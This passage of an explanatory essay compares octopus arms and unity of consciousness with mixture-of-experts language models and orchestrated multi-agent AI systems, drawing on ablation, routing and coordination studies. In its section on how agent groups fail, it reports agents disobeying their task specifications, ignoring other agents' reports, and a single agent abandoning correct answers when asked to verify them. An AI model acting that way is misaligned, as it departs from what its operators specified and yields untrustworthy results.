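The psychologist Jennifer Mather, who has studied octopus behaviour for decades, thinks the evidence favours unity. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness: Unity* (Mather, 2021) considers several features that might seem to divide the animal: the two sides of its brain work differently, its arms hold much of the control, and its senses can compete with one another. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness: Valence* (Mather, 2022), the last paper in the same series, lists "neural unity" among the features octopuses may have as a basis for consciousness.

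Some of the best evidence comes from learning. An octopus that has learned a task with one eye can later do it with the other, although less accurately. In the maze experiments, octopuses also used what they had learned with one arm to guide another. The octopus's nervous system clearly combines information that arrived in different places. This counts against the idea that an octopus is nine separate learners, but it is only evidence about access to information. Inferring unified experience from it requires the same disputed step as in the split-brain case.

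In *Distributed Nervous System, Disunified Consciousness?*, a reply to Carls-Diamante, van Woerkum (2020) objects to the assumption that a unified consciousness needs a unified nervous system, partly because it is unclear what "unified" means in either case. On this view, the structure of consciousness depends on how an animal integrates sensation and movement as it deals with the world, so we can't determine from a diagram of its nervous system whether its experience is divided.

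When an octopus holds a crab with three arms and watches it struggle, its arms and eyes all respond to the same object, and each movement of the crab changes what several of them sense. The crab and the way the octopus handles it help to connect these sensations, regardless of how the nerves are arranged. This is a good reason not to infer a divided consciousness from a distributed nervous system, but it doesn't prove that the octopus's consciousness is unified or show whether the octopus is conscious at all.

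### Gottlieb's four questions

Gottlieb wrote his 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, which was studying how to divide resources between efforts to help different species. The number of subjects in each animal matters for that decision. If an octopus contains nine beings that can suffer equally, protecting one octopus could do nine times as much good as it appears to.

He assumes that a being has welfare only if it can have conscious experiences that feel good or bad, that unconscious mental states can produce sophisticated behaviour, and that each animal contains one subject unless strong evidence shows otherwise. He then works through a series of questions, each of which arises only if the answer to the previous one is yes.

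1. Do the arms have minds? Gottlieb finds some evidence for this in Carls-Diamante's work, but thinks that her undemanding notion of cognition makes it a poor guide to consciousness.
2. Are those minds conscious? He finds no evidence that they are. One sign of consciousness that researchers look for is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect two events with a gap between them. Humans seem to learn such connections only when they are aware of both events. Another sign is quickly learning that a rule has been reversed, which whole octopuses seem able to do. Nobody has shown either ability in an arm alone.
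3. Can the arms feel good or bad? Again he finds no evidence. A severed arm pulls away from a pinprick, but so do the legs of people with complete spinal injuries, who feel nothing there.
4. If there are several subjects with welfare, does harm to one also harm the others? Gottlieb doesn't get this far.

Crook (2021) injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid, and they groomed the spot until she numbed it with a local anaesthetic. They also came to prefer the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic to the one where they had received the acid. This is good evidence that octopuses feel pain. But Crook argues that the brain, not the arm, processes the harmful signals, so Gottlieb suggests that an octopus may feel pain in its arm without the arm itself feeling anything.

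Theories of consciousness also give little support to the idea that the arms are conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when its content is available throughout a system for planning, reasoning and decision-making. Octopuses may well have such a workspace, but Gottlieb and Fischer point out that a conscious arm would need one of its own. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integration, seems more favourable because it implies that even very simple systems can be conscious. But it places consciousness only where integration peaks, which in an intact octopus may be outside the arms.

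Gottlieb ends with a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.025 that octopuses normally contain up to nine subjects with welfare. His credence that they do so in rare contexts, such as after the loss of every arm or while the brain isn't exerting control, is 0.035. For two subjects in a split-brain patient, he would go as high as 0.1. He reached these figures by judgement rather than calculation.

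A probability of 0.025 is small but not negligible. A 2.5 per cent chance of nine subjects and a 97.5 per cent chance of one give an expected number of 1.2, so an octopus would count for a fifth more than a single subject if an arm could suffer as much as the brain. The contexts behind his other figure are also probably not all rare. Losing every arm certainly is, but an animal that hunts by feeling around in crevices may often leave its arms to search on their own.

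### Does the one-subject default beg the question?

Gottlieb examines the available evidence and allows it to overturn his default, so his argument isn't strictly circular. It can look circular because the default takes a position on whether each animal contains one subject, which is what the two sides dispute. Where evidence is missing, the default determines his conclusion, and for octopus arms evidence is missing on almost every point.

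If researchers had thoroughly tested isolated arms for trace conditioning and found none, that would count against the arms being conscious. Gottlieb cites no such tests and can say only that nobody has positive evidence that the arms are conscious. This lack of evidence would be a reason to suspend judgement if not for the default, which turns it into a reason to conclude that they aren't.

Some default of this kind seems hard to avoid, because without one we would also have to suspend judgement about whether a person's spinal cord has private experiences. But people got the habit of counting one subject per animal from thinking about themselves and other vertebrates, whose nervous systems are far more centralised. Each octopus arm has nearly as many neurons as the brain, so size alone can't justify treating the brain as a subject and the arm as only a part.

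A better reason to favour the brain is that learning by touch depends on it, and it combines what the eyes and the arms detect. Most of the signs of consciousness that researchers look for in octopuses are abilities of this sort. These signs are some evidence for a single, brain-based subject even without the default, but not enough to justify a figure as low as 0.025.

Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) make many of the same criticisms but conclude only that nobody has yet made a good case for the multitudes view in octopuses. They say they haven't argued that the view is false. Their conclusion is easier to defend because it doesn't require anyone to accept a default view.

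### Unity as a matter of degree

So far the dispute has been about how many minds an octopus has. Birch and colleagues instead treat unity as one of five respects in which animals' consciousness can vary, along with the richness of perception, the richness of positive and negative feeling, integration over time, and self-awareness. An animal could rank high in one respect and low in another, so animals could not be ranked on a single scale from less to more conscious.

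They conjecture from anatomy that experience is more unified in mammals than in birds, which have no corpus callosum, and more unified in birds than in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. They leave open whether an octopus has one perspective on the world, two or nine, and say that more detailed evidence could overturn the ranking.

Researchers could get some of that evidence by testing whether an animal can use one eye to do what it learned with the other. Pigeons can when the task appears in the lower front part of their visual field, which guides pecking, but nearly all fail when it appears in the upper front or at the sides. Octopuses do transfer learning between eyes, so on this test they look at least as unified as pigeons, contrary to the conjecture. Researchers can also show the two eyes conflicting information and see whether the animal settles on one response,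 or record whether half its brain sleeps while the other half stays awake, as happens in dolphins, seals and various birds.

Even if any two experiences either belong together or don't, an animal's unity could come in degrees, because it has many experiences at once and some pairs might be unified while others aren't. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* adds that an animal with very low unity may contain more than one consciousness, so a graded scale still leaves the question of how many there are. Gottlieb and Fischer assume that this question always has a definite answer. If partial unity is possible, it may sometimes have none, and "one or several?" would then be the wrong question to ask about an octopus.

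### Coherent action doesn't establish unified experience

The people in this dispute largely agree about what octopuses do. Carls-Diamante, who has argued hardest for experience in the arms, treats the intact octopus as a coherent agent, as Mather does. They still disagree about octopus experience, because more than one account of it fits the behaviour.

Coherent action could occur without unified experience in two ways. Parts could work together without any experience, much as P.S. chose the safer house without being aware of the fire. Or they could work together while each has its own experience. If Schechter is right, split-brain patients are an example of the second, since their division shows up mostly in experiments and they act as one person in everyday life. Their everyday coherence hasn't been enough to prove her wrong, even though researchers can question them for hours.

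Van Woerkum's view ties action and experience together most closely, because it explains the structure of consciousness partly by how an animal integrates what it senses with what it does. But it only explains how experience is organised in animals that have it, and gives no reason to think that every well-coordinated system has experiences.

Likewise, even if a group of AI agents passed all four tests of coherence, that wouldn't show whether it had any experience, unified or otherwise. Gottlieb's default wouldn't settle the question either, because it assigns one subject to each organism and a group of programs isn't an organism. An engineer who wants only coherent action can learn from the octopus without knowing how many minds it has. Samzliu's claim that the arms are clearly one fairly describes how an octopus hunts, but nobody knows whether the animal's experience is also unified.

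## Are the experts in a mixture-of-experts model like arms?

The name "mixture of experts" suggests a team of specialists, and classical versions were close to that. Each expert was a local model that handled one region of the possible inputs, according to *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026). The kind in today's language models goes back to a 2017 paper by Shazeer and colleagues. Engineers use it mainly to save computation, since a model can store a very large number of weights while using only a small share of them on any one token.

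### How the router picks experts

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed about the token so far. A step called attention brings in information from other tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately to produce an update, which the model adds to the token's vector. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router and the experts replace this feed-forward network.

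Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the output of such a layer as a weighted sum:

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*)

Here *x* is the token's vector as it reaches the experts, *n* is the number of experts in the layer, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the vector that expert *i* computes from *x*, *g*ᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert, and *y* is the update. The router scores every expert, keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the other experts' weights to zero, so the model can skip those experts.

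Suppose a layer has eight experts, *k* is 2, and the token is "bank" in a sentence about a river. The router produces these made-up scores:

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −2.1 |

1. The router keeps experts 3 and 7, which have the highest scores.
2. It turns their scores into weights with a function called softmax, which raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total. This gives 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 10.11, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. (Some models apply softmax to all eight scores instead.)
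3. The two experts run. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose these have two, and that expert 3 produces (4, −1) and expert 7 produces (0, 3).
4. The layer multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results, which gives (2.92, 0.08).
5. The model adds this update to the token's vector and moves on to the next layer, which has its own router and its own eight experts. Expert 3 in that layer has no special connection to expert 3 in this one.

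The numbers in real models are much larger. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each of 48 layers and uses eight per layer, so each token passes through 384 experts. An answer of 500 tokens takes 24,000 routing decisions. The router may pick the same expert often, but it chooses again for every token at every layer and never assigns one expert to a whole answer or even a whole sentence.

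### Experts as a society of mind

People who see experts as semi-autonomous parts usually compare them to parts of a human mind. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that human intelligence comes from many simple agents working together. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) summarises this as the idea that each agent is competent in a narrow domain and none could produce alone what they produce together. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired AI, similarly compares experts to the specialised regions of the brain. Some people online go further and suggest that a mixture-of-experts model appears to be one speaker but is really a society, much as a person feels like a single self.

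An octopus's brain selects and scales a movement, and the arm supplies the details. Similarly, a router selects an expert and scales its output by a single number, and the expert's weights determine the details of the computation. In both cases, a very short command sets off a lot of work in the part that receives it.

But the members of a society can hold different views, and we can't say which expert wrote a sentence or held an opinion in Qwen3's answer, because 384 experts contribute to every token. Researchers have found something like a debate inside AI models, but not between experts. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) describes how models trained to reason at length write out exchanges between perspectives with different personalities and areas of knowledge. According to a later essay by the same team, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), training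 increases this behavior even when it rewards only correct answers. The whole model writes the text in which these perspectives appear. The team found them in both DeepSeek-R1, which has experts, and QwQ-32B, which has none, so they can't depend on experts.

### What an expert lacks

Unlike an octopus arm, an expert can't sense or act for itself. Its only input is a vector that the rest of the network computes, and its only output is another vector that the network adds in. It has no private information, because every other expert in the layer could receive the same input. An octopus's suckers, by contrast, can feel things inside a crevice that the animal can't see.

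An expert keeps nothing from one token to the next. The model carries information between tokens through attention, which is not part of any expert. An expert also has no goal of its own. Engineers normally train all the experts and the router together to predict the next token, often with an added penalty if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts.

A severed arm can do more than an expert removed from its model. The arm still grasps, and severed arms made recognisable reaches, though only when an experimenter stimulated them. An expert outside the model is a file of numbers that likewise does nothing without input. If someone feeds it a vector, it produces a list of numbers that has no effect on anything until the rest of a model turns it into a prediction.

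### What experts specialise in

Experts might still resemble a team if each had its own subject. Some researchers have reported experts that specialize in broad topics such as biology or coding, while others have found that routing depends mostly on grammar or on which token is being processed.

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, looked for topic specialists in DeepSeekMoE, which uses six of 64 routed experts at each layer. With even routing, each expert would process about 9.4 per cent of the tokens in any domain. On English text, French questions and school mathematics, only a few experts processed significantly more than that. Language seems to affect routing more in some models than in others. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing on Hebrew and English and found that 56.2 per cent of the experts in a Qwen model were used more for one language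 than the other, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts do specialise, but in something much narrower than a topic. They had a language model read 20 passages in which an expert had made a large contribution and describe the expert's role in one sentence. They then tested whether a model could use that description to identify new passages where the expert was active. Across every expert in 14 layers of three models, most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. One expert in the model OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another helps complete chemical names after endings such as "-amine", and an expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

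The same AI model wrote the descriptions and judged them, so a high score may partly reflect the model's consistency with itself. In a more convincing test, the researchers had sentences written to suit 30 of the OLMoE experts, checked them by hand, and measured how much each expert contributed to the expected word. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. In 80 per cent of cases, the router didn't select the expert for sentences meant for other experts. Herbst and colleagues compare language models to "modular toolboxes", which suits these results better than comparing them to a society, because tools can be highly specialised without being semi-autonomous.

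Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *The Illusion of Specialization* how little the choice of experts changes with the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, into nine domains and recorded the routing in three models. In the layers they list, a "standing committee" of two to five experts took between 29.7 and 70.5 per cent of the routing weight across domains. Common words such as "the" and "which" repeatedly went to the committee, while technical terms went to a changing set of other experts. However, they usually measured routing at the last token of each question. Exam prompts tend to end the same way whatever the subject, which could make the committee look more dominant than it is.

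These findings conflict less than they seem to if the expert is the wrong unit to study. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined individual neurons, the computing units inside each expert, in six models. For each kind of text, such as medicine or code, they picked the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent.

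A model therefore has specialised machinery for medicine, but it is spread over experts that also contain machinery for other subjects. The router still tends to select experts with many neurons for the subject at hand, which explains why some researchers see topic specialists. An expert does badly on Carls-Diamante's criteria for a cognitive system because, although it has a clear boundary in the code, the machinery for a subject crosses that boundary and no expert can do its job alone.

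### What happens when researchers remove experts

Removing most of the experts working on a token often makes surprisingly little difference. When Chaudhari and colleagues used only the highest-weighted expert instead of all six, DeepSeekMoE's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 5 per cent.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed experts from OLMoE, which uses eight experts per layer, one layer and one token at a time. In the five early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight lowered the probability the model gave the correct next token by only about 8 per cent on average. In the last layer, the same removal lowered it by about 35 per cent. A model can probably tolerate damage to an early layer because later layers can still compensate for it.

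They also tested whether common routing statistics, such as how often the router selects an expert, predict which experts matter. None did so reliably across three models and 60 combinations of statistic and layer. With 200 tokens for each combination, the tests could have missed small effects, but an expert the router selects often clearly isn't always important.

A few experts matter a great deal. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found these "super experts" by looking for experts whose outputs contain extremely large values. The table shows average scores for the original models, with the super experts removed, and with other experts removed at random. The scores for DeepSeek-R1 come from five hard reasoning tests, and the others from nine more general ones.

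| Model | Super experts removed | Score before | Score after | Score after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 |

Super experts don't seem to specialize in anything the tests cover. Their extreme values create "attention sinks", tokens that absorb a large share of the model's attention and help it distribute the rest. Without super experts, attention is disrupted throughout the network. Engmann and colleagues may have found so much redundancy because super experts act strongly on attention-sink tokens, and a random sample of tokens would contain few of those.

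Wang and colleagues tested their standing committees by blocking them in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The model's share of correct MMLU answers fell from 0.39 to 0.12 for an early layer, 0.09 for a middle one and 0.03 for a late one. It gave no answer more than a third of the time. With the late committee blocked, only about 5 per cent of the answers it did give were correct, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably lost more than knowledge of the subjects. They didn't block other experts for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the damage was specific to the committee.

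The committees and the super experts are also different groups. In Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, none of the super experts is in the early-layer committees that Wang and colleagues list.

An octopus that loses an arm can manage with the others and grow a new one. Losing an expert affects a mixture-of-experts model differently. The model barely changes when it loses a typical expert, but losing a super expert is more like losing a vital organ than an arm.

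### Experts trained apart and joined later

In all these models, the experts were trained together. Experts that different people train separately are more like semi-autonomous parts, because each has its own history and can join or leave the system. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed such a system, FlexOlmo, for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model but can't share their data.

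Each data owner starts from the same public model and builds a version with two experts, both copied from that model. The owner freezes one copy and the attention layers, then trains the other copy on their own data. The owner also trains a vector that the router uses to send suitable text to the new expert. The developers then put all the new experts beside the public one and stack their vectors into a single router. The owners' experts have never trained together, but each was trained to work with the same frozen expert.

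Without that preparation, a router couldn't make separately trained experts work well together. In a test with four experts, the combined model averaged 46.7 on a set of benchmarks. When the researchers left out the training with a frozen partner, the average fell to 38.8 and the mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

Shi and colleagues also tried an arrangement closer to a brain choosing an arm, in which a classifier sent each question to one complete specialist model. The two classifiers they tested gave similar average scores (40.0 and 40.8) but very different mathematics scores (21.5 and 41.5). A wrong choice did more harm in this arrangement because no other specialist could contribute. FlexOlmo can mix experts differently for every token at every layer, so it depends less on any one choice.

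The full version has eight experts, and the developers gave its router some extra training on public data. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 41.8 for the best specialist model. The coding specialist still beat it at coding, by 21.0 to 17.2. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. We would expect this if experts were like specialised limbs, but the models with jointly trained experts didn't show it.

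FlexOlmo's experts are still not semi-autonomous. The specialists that Shi and colleagues tested separately were complete models with their own attention layers. As in any other mixture-of-experts model, an expert taken out of FlexOlmo can't function alone. The experts cohere because they started from the same point, share attention layers and were trained alongside the same partner, so training gave them some of the coherence that evolution gave the arms.

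### Coherent, but with hardly any autonomy

A mixture-of-experts model passes all four tests of coherence, mainly because its experts have so little independence that they could hardly fail.

If two experts push a token's vector in opposite directions, the weighted sum resolves the conflict automatically. Experts in the same layer don't affect each other, but their combined output changes what later layers receive, and attention carries its effects to later tokens. The router can exclude any expert by giving it a weight of zero, and never has to interrupt one because each expert finishes its work in a single step. Training adjusts all the experts for the same task, predicting text, even in FlexOlmo, where they learn from different data.

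Even a highly coherent system gives the existence claim very little support if its parts can't sense or act. If an expert has a counterpart in the octopus, it is probably a single segment of an arm's nerve cord, which is also of little use without its neighbours.

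## Do an orchestrator and its subagents form one coherent agent?

Subagents are the closest match to octopus arms in local autonomy. A subagent can search the web, read what it finds, change its approach and stop when it has an answer, without instructions for each step, while an expert in a mixture-of-experts model can only turn one list of numbers into another. But an octopus's arm and brain can exchange signals during a movement, whereas an orchestrator often gets nothing from a subagent until the subagent finishes.

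### One task from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrated system for answering research questions. Suppose a user of such a system asks which of two software companies, Alder and Cedar, grew faster in 2025. (The companies are invented, but the kind of mistake comes from *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* by Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026).)

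1. The orchestrator divides the question into two jobs, one for each company. The division hides an important condition, which is that both answers must cover the same twelve months.
2. The orchestrator writes a briefing for each subagent. Anthropic recommends an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Here each briefing asks for one company's revenue growth in 2025. If the user mentioned earlier that she cares about calendar years and the briefing leaves that out, the subagents never learn it.
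3. Each subagent starts in a separate context that contains only its briefing. This *context isolation* keeps a long search from filling up the orchestrator's context, but it also means that neither subagent can see the other's work.
4. The subagents search, read the results and adjust their queries. One finds that Alder grew 15 per cent over the calendar year. The other finds that Cedar grew 10 per cent in its financial year, which ended in March 2025.
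5. Each subagent sends back a summary. The orchestrator reads that Alder grew 15 per cent in 2025 and that Cedar grew 10 per cent in 2025. The dates stay behind in the subagents' contexts.
6. The orchestrator combines the summaries and answers that Alder grew faster. Over the calendar year, however, Cedar grew 20 per cent, so the answer is wrong.

Each subagent reported a true figure, and the orchestrator compared the figures correctly. In Anthropic's system, another agent then matches the report's claims to their sources. It would find a real source for each figure, so the citations would be accurate even though the answer was wrong.

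Early versions of Anthropic's system lost information mainly in the orchestrator's briefings to its subagents. When the orchestrator asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. More detailed briefings helped, but a briefing can only cover questions the orchestrator foresees.

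### Why sharing the task isn't enough

Showing every subagent the whole conversation is only a partial remedy. Yan (2025) explains why with an imaginary project in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, an essay for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. A user asks for a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent has to build the background, and another has to build the bird.

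In the first version of the example, each subagent sees only its own job. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the original game. The orchestrator then has to combine two parts that were each based on a misunderstanding.

In the next version, both subagents see everything that happened before the split, so both know which game they are copying. The bird and the background can still come out in different visual styles. Yan sums up the problem as "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". Here, each subagent chooses a style after the split, when it can't see what the other is doing.

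A single agent avoids the conflict by building the background first and then drawing a bird to match. Yan recommends using a single agent by default, although it is slower and its history can outgrow its context on a long task. He suggests using another model to compress the history into its key decisions, but warns that this is hard to get right.

A final check would also help with the game, because a reviewer who sees the bird against the background can spot the mismatch and send one of them back. The same check could fail with Alder and Cedar. Both summaries describe growth "in 2025", so a reviewer who reads only the summaries can't tell whether they cover the same months. Either the summaries must state the months, or the reviewer must look at the original sources.

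### The dispute between Anthropic and Cognition

Anthropic's account, published the day after Yan's essay, seemed to contradict it. On an internal test of research questions, a system with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent.

The comparison doesn't show that dividing the work caused the gain. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so the multi-agent system probably did several times more computation than the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem.

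The two companies also disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic was describing research, in which subagents mostly read, while Yan was writing mainly about software, in which they also write. If two subagents return conflicting reports, the orchestrator can discard one, but if they build incompatible parts of a program, someone has to rebuild one of the parts. Anthropic agreed that most coding offers fewer truly parallel tasks than research, and that multi-agent systems are poorly suited to work whose parts depend heavily on one another.

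Ten months later, Yan (2026) revised his position in *Multi-Agents*. Cognition now uses several agents on one task, but usually lets only one write the code while the others review or advise. A separate reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and about 58 per cent of those bugs are severe.

According to Yan, the reviewer works best when it starts with none of the coding agent's context. It then has to work out what the program does from the code alone, and it can question instructions that the coding agent simply followed. A shorter context also seems to make models more accurate. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the context, so we can't tell how large the advantage is. Isolation helps to catch errors here, in addition to saving space in the main agent's context, a benefit Yan noted in his first essay.

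Cognition has also partly adopted the design Yan first warned against. A manager agent can now divide a large project among child agents and coordinate their progress. Yan reports that managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and that agents acted as if their children had the same information they did, when they didn't. Child agents also didn't pass messages to the rest of the team by default, which he attributes to their training.

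### When dividing a task helps

Researchers have to hold the amount of computation roughly constant to separate the effect of dividing a task from the effect of using more computation on it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave each arrangement of agents the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of steps, so a single agent got more steps than each member of a group. They tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six kinds of task.

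Besides a single agent, they tested four kinds of group. In the first, an orchestrator directed the subagents. In the second, agents debated as equals until they agreed. The third had an orchestrator but also let subagents exchange messages. In the fourth, agents worked alone, and then a program joined their answers. The table gives the average percentage of tasks each arrangement completed.

| Task | One agent | Orchestrator and subagents | Best kind of group |
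|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 (orchestrator) |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 (debate) |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 (debate) |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 (mixed) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 (mixed) |

Across all tasks and groups, having more than one agent lowered performance by 0.3 per cent on average. But performance rose by 80.8 per cent in financial analysis with an orchestrator and fell by 70 per cent in Minecraft planning with independent agents.

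Financial analysis is easy to divide among subagents. One can read the news about a company's regulators while another reads its official filings and a third studies its operations, and none of them has to wait for the others. Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step changes what the next one needs. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. An orchestrated group had one subagent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third subagent, which made the wall, did necessary work.

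With the number of steps held constant, an orchestrator made almost no difference in web research. This is surprising because Anthropic reported a large gain for this kind of work. Sha and colleagues found the same on this benchmark until they trained their branching system. The tests and models differ from Anthropic's, but together these results suggest that much of Anthropic's gain came from extra computation.

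Kim and colleagues also found that groups of agents tend to stop helping once a single agent can complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because their statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in held-out results. An orchestrator also did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, even though the single agent completed only 34.4 per cent of them. The software and command-line tests used just 20 problems per combination. If the pattern holds, better models should make orchestration unnecessary for many of today's tasks, while leaving it useful for harder ones that divide cleanly.

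Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not how often the systems failed a task. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Adding agents can also increase the tokens each one uses. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development, tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and rose after that. This result measures token use, so it doesn't show how many agents build the best website.

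### How groups of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. It attributes 44.2 per cent of the failures to system design, as when an agent disobeys its task specification; 32.3 per cent to misalignment between agents, as when one ignores what another reported; and 23.5 per cent to poor checking of the results.

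If subagents were like octopus arms with bad connections, many of the failures we would expect would fall under misalignment between agents, and better connections should help. An octopus's arms can exchange signals without going through the brain, and engineers could similarly let subagents communicate without going through the orchestrator.

More recent evidence suggests that such links can also do harm. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents worked together over several rounds on subjects including medicine, coding and finance. Many errors appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. Agents agreed too early, or the group dropped a correct answer because only a minority supported it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often seeing other agents'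 answers helped.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which agents suppressed a correct minority view by criticising one another's probability estimates. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. An agent can therefore go wrong by paying either too much or too little attention to the others.

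Some failures occur whether or not the agents share an orchestrator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their information private. One type of failure it describes is "delegation without integration", in which an agent hands over a job and then doesn't use the result. Cemri's list, which comes from systems with a common orchestrator and workspace, includes the same failure under another name, so sharing an orchestrator doesn't guarantee that the orchestrator will use what its subagents send back.

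### A single decision-maker

One proposed way to achieve coherence is to let a single component make every important decision. Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) put groups of AI agents into Minecraft, where they could talk, gather materials and trade. Each agent contained about ten modules that ran at the same time, including separate ones for speech and action.

Modules that run separately can contradict each other. Suppose Bob asks another agent, Abby, for a pickaxe. Abby's speech module outputs "Sure thing!", but her action module sends her to explore. Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. A single call to a language model could produce both the words and the action, but Altera argues that this becomes impractical once the agent also has to control its gaze, face and limbs.

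Altera's solution was a "cognitive controller", a module that receives a limited selection of information from the other modules, makes one high-level decision and broadcasts it to them. If the controller decides to explore, the speech module has to produce speech consistent with exploring. As an example of what happens without such a controller, *Project Sid* cites split-brain patients whose left and right hands fight each other.

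An octopus also seems to combine a general command from the brain with details settled in the arms. Far fewer nerve fibres run from its brain to its arms than back, whereas Altera deliberately restricts what reaches its controller. The octopus settles some matters without any central decision. For example, a chemical in the skin keeps a sucker from attaching to another arm.

Altera's agents collected an average of 17 different items in their first 30 minutes, and they did worse without a module that compared an action's expected result with its actual result. This is good evidence that feedback helps, but it doesn't test the controller. Cemri and colleagues found more direct support for a single decision-maker, as success rose by 9.4 per cent when they gave one agent in a group the final say.

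An orchestrator is a decision-maker of this kind, but it typically sends each subagent a different message, and only at the start. If it could broadcast to running subagents that "2025" means the calendar year, it could prevent the error about Alder and Cedar, but someone would still have to notice that the definition mattered.

### Rivals with vetoes

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues try to make a multi-agent system coherent by setting its parts against each other. Their company, Isotopes AI, sells a system for financial analysis made up of planners, executors and critics. The planner sets out in advance what a successful result must contain, and the executors produce it. Each critic can veto the result within its own field, and a majority can't outvote it. The critics run on models from different companies than the agents whose work they check, to make shared blind spots less likely.

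In 522 customer sessions, 130 results passed the critics on the first attempt, 351 passed after the critics had sent them back, and users rejected the remaining 41. The company reports this as a 92.1 per cent success rate.

That figure measures whether users accepted the results, not whether they were correct. The company also couldn't measure how often critics rejected good work, so the 351 recovered sessions may include some that needed no correction. Second and later attempts used 38.6 per cent of the computing credits in sessions where critics intervened.

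In a separate test with a known answer, the system had to match nine invoices against a list of expenses and find a $40 discrepancy. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for a single agent. With so few trials, the gap could still be luck. The researchers also asked the single agent to verify its answer in five cases where it had been right, and it switched to a wrong answer in three. This fits Yan's finding that a separate reviewer is useful, though five cases are too few to establish much.

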